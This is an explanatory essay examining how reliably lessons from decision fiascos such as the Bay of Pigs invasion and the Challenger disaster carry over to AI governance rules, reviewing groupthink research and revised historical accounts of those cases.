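# How reliable are lessons from historical decision fiascos for AI governance design?

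## From a past failure to a rule for AI

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and oversight bodies that constrain how people build and release artificial intelligence. The field is young, and people who write proposals for it often borrow lessons from older failures in other fields. Two common examples are the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which the United States landed a small army of exiles in Cuba and lost it within three days, and the destruction of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Both are decision fiascos, meaning that a group or organisation made a decision that ended badly and people widely blame the outcome on how the group made it. A typical lesson from the pair is that insiders silenced doubts, so AI companies need an outside body that can stop a launch. One reason to question this reasoning is that calling a decision a fiasco already assumes part of the conclusion,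 namely that the way the group decided was to blame.

### What the label adds to a bad result

Many policies go wrong without becoming fiascos. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the Dutch scholars of government Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart and their colleagues argue that a failure becomes a full-blown fiasco only when, in the dominant public view, the damage is serious, particular officials caused it by their acts or omissions, those officials could have avoided it, and someone deserves blame. Their example is a river flood, which is a natural disaster if the public attributes it to freak rainfall and melting snow, but a policy fiasco if the public attributes it to politicians' neglect in raising the dikes.

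So the label joins a bad outcome to a judgement of blame. Bovens and colleagues argue that dispassionate analysis alone cannot establish any of the four claims, since each depends on norms and on how somebody presents the facts. That is probably too strong for the plainest cases, and Bovens and 't Hart (2016), in *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, allow that few observers would hesitate to call the invasion of Iraq or the sudden collapse of public infrastructure a failure. But they also found that a policy's reputation often doesn't match its performance. Most of the six countries they had compared went through major banking or currency crises after deregulating finance in the 1980s, sometimes at great cost, yet politicians faced little pressure to explain themselves. They think very similar causes led to the crash of 2008–9, but that time voters punished nearly every government responsible.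 A collection of famous fiascos is therefore a collection of the failures that made people angry, which is a different set from the worst failures.

Calling a decision a fiasco usually blames the process behind it, but a bad outcome does not prove that the process was bad. Poker players call the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome "resulting". In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), the statistician Mark Otto lays out the possible combinations of good and bad decisions with good and bad results. A good decision can have a bad result, as in a poker "bad beat", when a strong hand loses.

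| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | Deserved win | Bad beat |
| **Bad process** | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

Suppose 100 groups decide carefully and 100 decide carelessly, on equally risky matters, and 20 of the careful decisions fail along with 40 of the careless ones. An investigator who suspects carelessness in all 60 failures will be right about 40 and wrong about 20. Probably nobody will investigate the 60 careless decisions that succeeded. Otto thinks such dumb luck is the most damaging of the four cells, because people reward it before anyone notices the flaw.

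### The two cases in brief

In 1960 President Eisenhower authorised the CIA to plan the overthrow of Fidel Castro's government using Cuban exiles, and John F. Kennedy inherited the plan in January 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, gave an early version "a fair chance of ultimate success", but called its logistics marginal at best and warned that it needed a popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Arthur Schlesinger, Kennedy's special assistant, warned him in a memorandum that the world would attribute any landing to the United States, however well disguised. Senator William Fulbright opposed the plan at a meeting on 4 April, but the president's other advisers there supported it, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a digest of the records. Kennedy let it go ahead. To hide the American role, he had already made the CIA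 find a new landing site, and on the eve of the invasion he cancelled a second air strike on Castro's planes. More than a thousand exiles landed on 17 April. The surviving Cuban aircraft sank ships carrying their supplies, no uprising came, and the fighting ended on 19 April. The CIA's *The Bay of Pigs Invasion* counts 1,113 prisoners, and the History channel's *The Bay of Pigs invasion begins* puts the dead at over 100.

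On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would slow the O-rings that sealed the booster joints, and they wanted no launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who oversaw the boosters, challenged the advice. After conferring in private for about thirty minutes, Thiokol's managers recommended launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who gave final approval never learned of the engineers' objection. The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch. Hot gas leaked through a booster joint, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members,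 as EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Challenger Accident* records.

### Five steps from the case to the rule

Getting from events like these to a rule for AI companies takes five steps:

1. Someone picks a case.
2. Someone writes an account of it.
3. Someone names a cause.
4. The cause suggests a remedy.
5. A designer carries the remedy over to AI.

The lesson about silenced doubts shows how the choice of cases usually starts from failure. Irving Janis, the psychologist behind the theory of groupthink (the idea that pressure for agreement in a close-knit group spoils its judgement), began with the Bay of Pigs and what he called "other major fiascos". In an early draft of *Groupthink*, these were the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and the escalation in Vietnam. All these cases had gone badly, so he could not learn from them how often groups that decided well had behaved the same way.

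The next step is the written account of the failure. Its writers always know how events ended, and some also have a stake in the account. Warner (1998) recounts in *Lessons Unlearned* that inquiries into the Bay of Pigs began within days. Kennedy put a retired general, Maxwell Taylor, in charge of the main one. Its other members were the president's brother Robert, the head of the navy, and Allen Dulles, director of the CIA, which had planned the landing. The CIA's inspector general wrote a separate survey that angered senior colleagues, and the directorate that had run the operation wrote a formal rebuttal. Readers get a different story depending on which of these documents they read.

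The claim that insiders silenced doubts comes largely from Schlesinger. He put his objections on paper but barely raised them in the cabinet room, and in his memoir, which Janis quotes, he "bitterly reproached" himself for the silence. His account is good evidence about his own conduct, but the official record contains other explanations of the disaster. The State Department summary reports that Taylor's group faulted the planners for not making senior officials see the consequences of their decisions. It also faulted the attempt to run a battle from Washington, and found that Kennedy and his senior officials had relied on a false belief that the exiles could become guerrillas if they lost the beach. Bovens and 't Hart argue in *Frame multiplicity and policy fiascoes* that analysts of the same failure tend to produce very different explanations, each with its own allocation of blame and lesson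 for the future.

In the *Challenger* case, the doubters spoke up. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, testified that he and a colleague kept arguing in the private meeting until it was plain that nobody was listening. Managers who considered the matter settled did not pass the engineers' warning up. The lesson that "insiders silenced doubts" thus covers both a man who held back in the room and men who spoke up but whose message went no further. These different faults may well need different remedies.

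One proposed remedy is an outside body with the power to stop a launch. The Bay of Pigs gives some support for granting that power. Fulbright, an outsider, spoke against the invasion but could not veto it, and according to Janis, Kennedy moved to the next item on the agenda when he finished. In the *Challenger* case, people with the power to stop the launch already existed, but they lacked information. Four senior NASA officials told the Presidential Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, said that they would not have launched if they had had the information about temperature. An outside body would have lacked that information too, unless someone had a duty to provide it. Even if the engineers had reached such a body, it would have had the same thin data. When NASA asked Boisjoly that night to quantify his concern, he answered that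 he could not.

The remedy also has to work for AI. A shuttle launch is a single event at a fixed hour, whereas a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) can use a model internally for months, then release it to a few customers and later to everyone, so "launch" may not be the moment when stopping matters most. Thiokol's engineers could also cite a threshold, 53°F, from earlier flights, while a body that judges a new kind of model may have nothing comparable.

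The conclusion can be unreliable even if each of the five steps is fairly solid. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of being sound, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This figure is only an illustration, and the steps are not really independent, since a careful account makes the named cause more likely to be right. The figure also covers only this route to the conclusion, and an outside body with a veto might be an excellent idea on other grounds even if the history behind it is wrong.

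Defenders of such lessons can also point to detail that statistics seldom supply. The commission's record gives the sequence nearly hour by hour, from the engineers' first meeting at Thiokol's plant to the final approval, with the names of those who knew of the warning and those who did not. One case traced that closely can prove that a warning may stop two levels below the people who need it, but not how often that happens.

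### Two other kinds of evidence

A base rate is how often an event occurs across all relevant cases, including the ones nobody remembers. During the financial crisis of 2008–9, the Australian government subsidised home insulation, demand jumped, and four young workers died by electrocution within a few weeks. The programme became a national scandal that cost a minister his job. Yet there had been 200,000 installations, so the rate was one death in 50,000, which Bovens and 't Hart report was better than the industry's usual record. They write that the deaths "became a story rather than a statistic". The base rate undercuts the idea that the installations were unusually deadly, but it does not settle whether the programme was good, because four people still died and house fires also rose.

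A base rate depends on its reference class, the set of cases being counted. For example, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported heat damage to the O-rings in four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, about one in five, and in every colder launch. Someone who counted all launches together would have found a moderately worrying rate and missed that the cold launches belonged in a separate class.

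Comparative-institutional evidence instead shows whether one arrangement works better than another, using data on how different rules or organisations performed on the same kind of problem. A town that wants fewer crashes can compare its roundabouts with its traffic lights, provided the two sets of junctions carry similar traffic. The matching test for the lesson about AI companies would compare industries or countries where an outside body can halt a risky launch with similar ones where none can, to see which have fewer accidents and how much delay the outside check adds.

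Such comparisons can show that a notorious fiasco was handled better than a case that drew little attention. In the early years of AIDS, most countries struggled with HIV-infected blood, and most took roughly the same measures at about the same time. In France the number of infections was limited, yet a scandal followed in which ministers resigned and a former prime minister, Laurent Fabius, ended up in a criminal court. Bovens and 't Hart write that Spain's medical authorities did far worse, with many avoidable infections but little or no political fallout. A reformer looking for a fiasco to learn from would have found France, and might have spent years correcting the system that had performed better.

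## The groupthink theory and what tests of it found

Irving Janis built a general theory of groupthink from Schlesinger's regret about one meeting and similar material from other failures. If the theory is sound, a designer of AI rules who cites groupthink need not trust any single case. Researchers have been testing the theory since the 1970s. Some parts have held up fairly well, but the part Janis thought most important has done badly.

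### The model in order

In Janis's definition, groupthink occurs when members' "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". He and the psychologist Leon Mann traced it to stress. Someone who faces a frightening decision may stop looking for information, explain away warnings and forget inconvenient facts. Janis and Mann thought a group could do the same and relieve its stress by suppressing criticism.

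Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, lay the model out as a chain in which each stage brings on the next.

| Stage | What Janis put there |
|---|---|
| Conditions beforehand | Cohesion; four structural faults (insulation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favoured option, no settled procedure for weighing options, members with similar backgrounds and views); two kinds of stress (an outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, and low self-esteem after recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma) |
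| Pressure for agreement | Members seek consensus ahead of a sound choice |
| Eight symptoms | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; shared excuses for ignoring warnings; stereotyped views of opponents; self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards", members who keep unwelcome information away from the group |
| Seven defects in the decision | Too few alternatives; too few objectives; no second look at the preferred choice; no second look at rejected ones; poor search for information; bias in using it; no contingency plans |
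| Outcome | Low probability of success |

The causal chain in the groupthink theory has 24 variables, including the pressure for agreement and the outcome. In this reading of the Bay of Pigs, Schlesinger's silence in the cabinet room was a symptom of groupthink, and the lack of a workable fallback for exiles stuck on a beach was a defect in the decision-making.

Janis held that groupthink could not occur without at least moderate cohesion, meaning that members want to belong to their group, although a cohesive group might still decide well. In 1989 he wrote that a few of the eight symptoms are not enough to call a failure groupthink, so one adviser's silence would not qualify. Practically all the symptoms have to be present, along with the conditions that lead to groupthink and the defects in decision-making that result from it.

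Janis compared his four original fiascos with two group decisions that he judged careful, or "vigilant" in his terms. One was the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. The other was the response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy, with many of the advisers who had backed the Bay of Pigs, settled on a naval blockade. These two successes were his only comparison cases, and he chose all six cases himself.

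In 1982 Janis added the Nixon White House's cover-up of the Watergate burglary, which he came to regard as his best example. In a review of the research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) notes that Janis meant Watergate as a test of how general the theory was, but also took two new conditions from it, similarity among members and stress from outside threats. A case used to revise a theory is a poor test of it, because the revised theory will naturally fit that case.

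Watergate also shows how loosely the term "cohesion" can be applied. In 1974 Bertram Raven mapped the relations among twelve members of Nixon's circle and found that they didn't especially like one another, but were loyal to Nixon and strongly wanted to belong. Janis replied that the real decision-makers were a core of five who did get along. He may have been right, but an analyst who can redefine the group after seeing the evidence can find cohesion almost anywhere.

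### Tests on historical cases

*Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and three colleagues, 1992) was the most ambitious test on historical cases. It covered Janis's seven cases and three more that he had suspected of groupthink but never analysed closely. These were Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, President Ford's operation to free the crew of the *Mayaguez* after Cambodian forces seized the ship, and President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran.

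The researchers used a Q-sort, a method that turns a reader's impression of a group into numbers. The reader sorts cards, each bearing a statement about the group, such as that the leader tolerates disagreement, into piles from least to most characteristic. Each pile takes a fixed number of cards, so the reader cannot mark everything as highly characteristic. The researchers also work out how the cards would be sorted for an ideal case of groupthink and for an ideal vigilant group. The correlations between the real sort and each ideal one show which the group resembles more.

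By this measure Janis had classified all seven of his own cases correctly, and appeasement also looked like groupthink, but the two rescue missions did not. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) quotes the study as finding that the policymakers in both missions "displayed many more symptoms of vigilance than of groupthink", yet the results were embarrassing. An earlier analyst, Smith, had found all eight symptoms in the Iran decision. Esser trusts the Q-sort more because Smith's analysis was more casual. The disagreement suggests that a person who informally searches a known failure for eight symptoms can find all eight where a more disciplined method finds few.

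Tetlock, Peterson and their colleagues then tested the chain with a statistical model that estimates how strong each link is when all the links operate together. Structural and procedural faults, such as a partial leader or the lack of a method, were strongly linked to pressure for agreement, that pressure to the symptoms, and the symptoms to the defects. Cohesion and stressful circumstances were only weakly linked to pressure for agreement, and the team suggested a simpler model without them.

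These findings rest on ten episodes, as described in books and articles whose writers knew how each had ended, which may have coloured their accounts of the meetings. The agreement with Janis on his seven cases is not very surprising, because he also relied on published histories. Bias is less likely to explain the finding on cohesion, since biased accounts would more likely have favoured his theory than undermined it.

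Clark McCauley (1989) reached a similar result by rereading Janis's own descriptions. He split the missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink, and then weighed carefully what form it should take. That gave him six groupthink decisions and two others. All eight groups were cohesive and under threat, so neither condition could explain why they differed. McCauley also examined six other conditions. By Aldag and Fuller's count, these were present 21 times out of a possible 36 in the groupthink decisions and 5 out of 12 in the other two. Without Watergate, where all six were present, the first figure drops to 15 out of 30, a rate only slightly higher than in the other two. Insulation, a leader who promoted one option, and similarity among members were the best predictors, but eight decisions are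 too few for this to be more than suggestive.

McCauley also asked whether members had come to agree or had only gone along in public. He found evidence of mere compliance in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, and of persuasion in the other four. Inviting members to voice doubts therefore helps a leader only when they are merely complying, because members who have persuaded one another have no doubts to report.

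Janis himself took part in a larger test of the link between poor process and bad results. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored presidential decisions in 19 crises since the Second World War for the seven defects. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects in decision-making tended to end worse on both counts. The design improves on Janis's books because outsiders judged the outcomes and the sample was larger. But it tests only the link between process and result, so it cannot support his claims about cohesion or the symptoms. The correlation might also arise because very hard crises cause both sloppy meetings and bad outcomes.

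Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, challenged the evidence behind the scores. He argued that new evidence on the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, showed the study's sources to be incomplete. He also questioned the study's conclusions and its standard for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The exchange was about one crisis, but it bears on the other 18 because scholars know less about what people said in those meetings.

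Later work makes the link between process and outcome more believable. In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow re-examined the same 19 crises to find what led to the defects. They found that five conditions mattered: the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership, the lack of a tradition of methodical procedure, and three that Janis had classed as symptoms (overestimating the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity). In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), they took 31 new cases from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign-policy experts rate the outcomes. Group structure and the quality of information processing both correlated with the outcomes, while features of the situation mattered very little. This is evidence against the suspicion that the difficulty of the crises explains the whole link, though Schafer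 and Crichlow still scored each process from written case studies.

In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) used a Q-sort to compare the top teams of seven Fortune 500 companies during periods of success and failure. How a team made decisions was associated with how its company performed, but groupthink was far from a perfect match for the failing teams, as was vigilance for the successful ones.

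### Laboratory tests

Experimenters, unlike historians, can change one condition while holding the others constant. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink, most of which varied the group's cohesion, leader or procedure.

Matie Flowers (1977) put undergraduates into teams of four to play school administrators in a crisis involving an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision, and others to invite ideas. Each member held some facts that nobody else had, and Flowers counted how many of these the team shared. Teams with directive leaders shared fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

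In an experiment by Carrie Leana (1985), student teams had twenty minutes to decide which employees a company should lay off. Teams whose leaders announced a preference early discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's choice, even though their members privately agreed with it less. Cohesion had one significant effect, and it was the opposite of what Janis predicted. Strangers held back more than students who had worked together for fifteen weeks.

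Of the five studies that looked at leadership, four supported Janis. In the fifth, by Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari, groups whose leaders promoted one option discouraged dissent more but also considered more alternatives. Seven studies looked at cohesion, and Esser reported weak or mixed support for the theory in four of them and strong support in none. Three of the seven found less self-censorship in the more cohesive groups, which makes sense if people speak more freely among those they know and trust.

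Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in a 1994 meta-analysis and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Their data did suggest that cohesion harmed decisions in large groups whose members were held together by liking for one another rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group. Janis's worry may therefore apply to a narrower kind of group than the one he described.

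Janis's claims about procedure held up better than his claims about cohesion, and three of the four studies that tested procedure gave him some support. John Courtright (1978) found that cohesive groups with instructions to limit their discussion voiced the least disagreement. Michael Callaway and Esser (1984) at first found no effect, then regrouped their teams by how close the members said they felt. In this second analysis, highly cohesive teams without a proper procedure made the worst decisions, and moderately cohesive teams made the best. But they regrouped the teams after the data were in, and as Aldag and Fuller point out, the pattern appeared on only one of the two tasks.

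The finding on leadership has two limits. First, Aldag and Fuller observe that a leader who closes off alternatives will almost by definition produce a group that surveys too few of them, so part of the link between leadership and defects comes from how the terms are defined. Second, nobody had shown that the decisions got worse. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues reviewed six earlier experiments that varied several of Janis's conditions and found no evidence of poorer decisions under groupthink conditions. Flowers had not measured decision quality. A directive leader narrows the discussion, but in these short tasks that did no measurable harm.

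The fullest laboratory test of the theory is Park (2000), *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, which measured all 24 variables at once. Park formed 64 groups of four, videotaped their discussions and coded the tapes. The data confirmed two of the 23 predicted relationships. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?*, adds that seven of the others were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the two confirmations are weak evidence for the theory, but the seven reversals are unlikely to be due to chance. Park concluded only that Janis's predictions were partially correct.

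Since then researchers have mostly not tested the full model. Recent experiments test single parts of it, especially cohesion. For *In no uncertain terms* (2023), Ritter, Pritz and colleagues had groups of six people repeatedly choose among four options whose payoffs they had to learn by trial. In half of the conditions, each person received a bonus of 3 cents for every other member who chose the same option, to encourage cohesion. If cohesion harms judgement, these groups should have settled too early on a mediocre option. In both experiments, one with 18 groups and one with 16, the groups found the best option with or without the bonus. The researchers suspect that the task was too easy, since the best option paid well over twice as much on average as the next, so the result is weak evidence about hard decisions. A payment for matching others is also a poor substitute for the loyalty that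 Janis had in mind.

### Bad theory or bad tests

Groupthink theory has been cited far more often than it has been tested. Aldag and Fuller counted more than 700 citations of Janis's work between January 1989 and June 1992. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical investigations in 25 years. The theory has remained famous. Aldag reports that Dominic Cummings, formerly the British prime minister's chief adviser, used the term "groupthink" fifteen times when he testified to Parliament about the government's response to Covid-19.

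Aldag and Fuller make three main criticisms of Janis's groupthink theory. First, it rests on a handful of cases, all grave matters of state, so applying it to an ordinary committee is risky. Second, it posits a rigid sequence from conditions to symptoms to defects to failure, and no study they knew of had confirmed the whole sequence. Third, research on it concentrates on failures, which they compare to judging a football team only by its fumbles and interceptions. They add that looking only at fiascos makes it impossible to learn even what causes fiascos. They also compare the theory to Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which likewise grew out of a small and unusual set of people, appealed to intuition and failed to win consistent support.

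The last complaint is a bit unfair to Janis, who did use two successes, but it fits much of the work that followed. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer went through the Presidential Commission's report on *Challenger* and coded 88 statements as evidence for or against groupthink. The statements in favour outnumbered those against by two to one, and the ratio rose in the last 24 hours before launch. But Esser and Lindoerfer had no comparison group, so their study can't show whether the ratio would be different for a launch that went well. They admitted that their results might fit any theory of poor decision-making. Aldag and Fuller note that no statement in the report gave information about cohesion, the condition that Janis thought essential. They also think the rise before launch may only show a group converging on a decision, as every group must before it acts.

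Defenders of the theory can adopt a looser reading, in which some of the symptoms are enough and their order matters little. Esser and Lindoerfer took roughly this view, treating groupthink as a syndrome that an analyst recognises by its overall pattern. Aldag and Fuller answer that belief in one's decision and pressure to agree occur in most groups, and may even help when the majority is right. Because these symptoms are so common, a loose reading is easy to confirm. Aldag notes that some writers use the word for whatever happened before a bad decision. Every bad group decision is then groupthink by definition, so calling it groupthink doesn't explain why it went wrong.

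The more interesting defence of the theory is that the experiments never created the conditions they were meant to study. Turner and colleagues point out that a made-up crisis in a classroom has few personal consequences for a student, whereas the threat Janis had in mind was the fear of failure and of losing self-respect. A team of friends is also not quite what he meant by cohesion, because its members may see themselves as individuals who like each other rather than as a group with a name and a reputation. Turner and colleagues also suspect that some tasks were too insensitive for a bad process to affect the measured result.

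Turner and colleagues ran their own experiments. To create cohesion, they had group members wear group labels and discuss what they had in common. To create threat, they told each group that a video of its discussion would be shown in training classes if it performed poorly. The groups had to solve a management problem about a work team slowed down by an ageing member. Groups under both high threat and high cohesion made poor decisions. In a later experiment, some groups under the same conditions also got an excuse in advance for doing badly, and their decisions were significantly better. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is a collective effort to protect the group's good image, and that having an excuse makes this effort less necessary.

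This is probably the best laboratory evidence for Janis's theory, and it answers the objection that nobody could produce the poor decisions he described. It gives less support to his account of what causes them. Groups with low threat and low cohesion did just as badly, which a strict reading of the theory would not predict. The cohesive groups again reported less self-censorship. Threat and cohesion each affected some of the reported symptoms, but combining them had no further effect on the symptoms. So the experiments produced poor decisions without the earlier stages that were supposed to lead to them.

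Weak laboratory conditions can't explain the historical results either, because the ten groups in Tetlock and Peterson's study were real, with wars and careers at stake, and cohesion still had only a weak link to pressure for agreement. A defender of the theory could reply that cabinets and crisis committees are nearly all cohesive, which leaves too little variation for an effect to show. That is a fair point about McCauley's eight decisions in particular, but it also means that the cases Janis built the theory on could never have shown that cohesion was the cause.

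### Symptoms in ordinary groups

The social psychologist Robert Baron offered a different explanation in his 2005 review *So Right It's Wrong*. He thought Janis had described the symptoms accurately but overestimated how unusual they were. In Baron's view, people suppress doubts, pressure dissenters and overrate their own side in many everyday groups, even among near-strangers under no great threat. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011), a survey that includes Baron's view among others, found that only a few of the 24 variables had been adequately tested.

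If Baron is right, strangers already hold back their doubts, so making them friends cannot add much. That would explain why the experiments on cohesion kept finding no effect. But the theory would also lose most of its use for explaining disasters. Suppose, hypothetically, that self-censorship occurs in 85 of every 100 groups that fail and in 80 of every 100 that succeed. Investigators who found it in a failed group would then have learned almost nothing about why the group failed, however vivid the testimony. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates across a broad sample of groups.

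The closest thing to such a measurement is Choi and Kim's survey of 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations, each of which had recently gone through a crisis. Members rated six of the eight symptoms, the team's defects and how well it had resolved the crisis. If the symptoms belong to one syndrome, teams that score high on one should tend to score high on the others. They hardly did, and the combined scale had a reliability of 0.25. A value of 1 would mean perfect consistency, and researchers usually want about 0.7.

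The symptoms instead fell into two sets. Pressure on dissenters, shared rationalising and self-censorship correlated with defective decisions at 0.44, much as Janis would expect. The illusions of invulnerability and unanimity and the belief in the group's morality formed the second set, which Choi and Kim called group identity. Teams high on group identity reported better performance, with a correlation of 0.47. Neither the first set nor the decision defects had a statistically significant link to performance. Performance correlated most strongly, at 0.56, with how actively the team had dealt with people outside it.

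These figures may be skewed because the teams rated themselves after the crisis, and a team that had come through well could easily remember itself as more united and confident than it was. The scale for group identity was also unreliable, and Choi and Kim call that part of their results tentative. Even so, a theory whose symptoms do not consistently occur together is a weak reason to tell a team to be less confident and united.

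### Which parts survive

The best-supported part of Janis's theory is that a group discusses fewer options when its leader states a preference early and argues for it. This result appears in both the experiments and the historical comparisons. The evidence for settled procedures is nearly as good. The claim that a careless process tends to lead to worse results also has decent support, first from 19 crises and then from 31 others. This is only a tendency, since the *Mayaguez* and Iran rescue operations both went badly after fairly careful deliberation. None of these three ideas is unique to groupthink.

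Tests have not supported the general claim that cohesion causes groupthink, though it may do so in large groups held together by personal liking. Turner and colleagues' results leave open the possibility that cohesion matters when a group also fears for its reputation. The evidence that stress is a cause is weak. The eight symptoms describe how people do behave in meetings, but there is little evidence that they form a single syndrome or distinguish the groups that fail.

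In 1998 Esser thought it was too early to judge the whole theory, which was reasonable then but is harder to defend after Park's study. A designer who worries that an AI company's staff are too close-knit is relying on the part of Janis's theory with the least evidence. There is better evidence for worrying that a chief executive will open the release meeting by announcing the launch date.

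## How the famous cases changed when new evidence appeared

Janis based his account of the Bay of Pigs largely on the memoirs of men who had worked for Kennedy. He could not read the CIA's inquiry, because the agency kept it secret until the late 1990s. Since he wrote, governments have released records, participants have talked to historians, and researchers have reread the old documents with new questions. The Bay of Pigs, the Cuban missile crisis and *Challenger* now each have several competing explanations, and a designer who takes a rule from one explanation may find that another supports a different rule.

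### The Bay of Pigs

In Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs, able advisers in a close-knit group kept quiet to preserve its agreement. Piero Gleijeses's *Ships in the Night* (1995) gives a different explanation, based on newly declassified papers and interviews with people from the CIA, the White House and the State Department. He argues that the White House and the CIA made incompatible assumptions about what would happen if the landing failed. The White House thought the exiles could escape and fight on as guerrillas. CIA officials said they agreed, but privately expected Kennedy to send in American troops rather than let the exiles lose.

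Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, drafted an article about the Bay of Pigs invasion but never published it. In handwritten notes, he explained that the planners had accepted restrictions they thought unwise because they felt that in a real crisis "any action required for success would be authorized". They had some reason to expect this, since they had begun work under Eisenhower, whose adviser Gordon Gray recalled him telling them not to start anything unless they meant to see it through. Dulles's final draft mostly answers the charge that the CIA had misled the president, according to *Confessions of Allen Dulles*.

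If Gleijeses is right, the problem was that two organisations disagreed without knowing it, and a franker discussion in the cabinet room would probably have missed this. The group was not close-knit either. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, remembered that many of the advisers were "strangers to each other", and Maxwell Taylor, who led the main inquiry, agreed. Gleijeses does concede in a footnote that there was "a certain amount of groupthink". The lesson of his account is that both sides should write down in advance what each will do if the plan fails.

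Gleijeses's account also has a weakness, because it relies on interviews from about thirty years later. Rusk remembered that the planners put very little on paper. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, looks less foolish if he was counting on the Marines than if he thought the exiles could succeed alone. But Dulles's notes, which are much older than the interviews, support the same account.

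The newer records and memoirs also support a political explanation, in which Kennedy judged his options mainly by the political damage each would do him, and the wish to keep a group united mattered less. He had favoured action against Castro during the 1960 campaign. History News Network's *The Two Stories About the Bay of Pigs You Never Heard* points out that if he had cancelled the invasion, the exiles would have accused him of abandoning them out of cowardice, and some business leaders who knew of the plans would surely have leaked word of his weakness. On this reading, a leader may hear every warning and still prefer a gamble to certain embarrassment. More dissent among his advisers would not help such a leader much, but an early decision point, when he could still stop without much embarrassment, might.

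The CIA's own inquiry, Lyman Kirkpatrick's *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961), blamed the agency, drawing on interviews with about 125 of its employees. A plan to slip small teams of guerrilla organisers into Cuba had turned into a landing by about 1,500 men against an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000. The agency had no intelligence that significant numbers of Cubans would join them. The people running the project were too overworked and too committed to reconsider it, and nobody uninvolved did so. Kirkpatrick thought they should have told the president that the operation ought to stop. He recommended a board of senior officers, some of them from the Pentagon and the State Department, to make "cold, hard appraisals at recurring intervals", a separate assessment by analysts with no part in covert work, and a channel to carry both to policymakers. Of the accounts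 of the invasion, this one is the most favourable to the case for having independent experts test AI models before release.

John McCone, who succeeded Dulles, burned most of the 20 copies of the survey (National Security Archive, 2026). In January 1962 Bissell gave his office's formal rebuttal, *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*, which his assistant Tracy Barnes had drafted. It conceded some errors of organisation but held that they had little to do with the defeat. It argued that the exiles ran out of ammunition because Castro's planes had cut off their supplies, and that the planes survived because Washington had limited the air strikes to protect a denial of involvement that few people believed. The rebuttal concluded that the United States should not back such an operation unless it had already decided to use whatever force success required. Kirkpatrick, however, asked whether a better-run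 project would ever have needed a presidential decision about air strikes, as the Deseret News reported when the survey became public.

The rebuttal also makes a good objection to independent appraisal. Kennedy had already asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for one, and they had judged the chances favourably. Bissell's office doubted that anyone could add more sceptics without adding to the confusion, and concluded that the only clear lesson was that "policy makers should not make mistakes, which is scarcely helpful". Kirkpatrick had recorded the chiefs as saying that they received the final plan only orally, regarded the operation as the CIA's business and assumed full air support. So outsiders did review the operation, but they had no written final plan and did not feel responsible for the result.

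Warner, a historian at the CIA, thinks that Kirkpatrick and Barnes were both partly right but talked past each other, and that both overlooked Guatemala. In 1954 a small force of CIA-trained exiles had invaded that country, and its president had fallen. The agency's planners took this as a sign that the shock of a landing could bring down a government. But the invasion had worked largely because CIA officers in the capital repeatedly met Guatemalan colonels and pressed them to remove the president. Nobody did this in Cuba. Castro had also studied Guatemala, and had filled the key military posts with loyal followers. If Warner is right, the Bay of Pigs, the most famous source of lessons about group decisions, happened partly because planners drew the wrong lesson from Guatemala.

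| Account | What went wrong | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Janis | Advisers kept doubts to themselves to preserve agreement | Have the leader invite criticism |
| Gleijeses | The White House and the CIA held different unstated assumptions about failure | Agree in writing on what happens if the plan fails |
| Political explanation | Cancelling looked worse to Kennedy than gambling | Decide early, while stopping is cheap |
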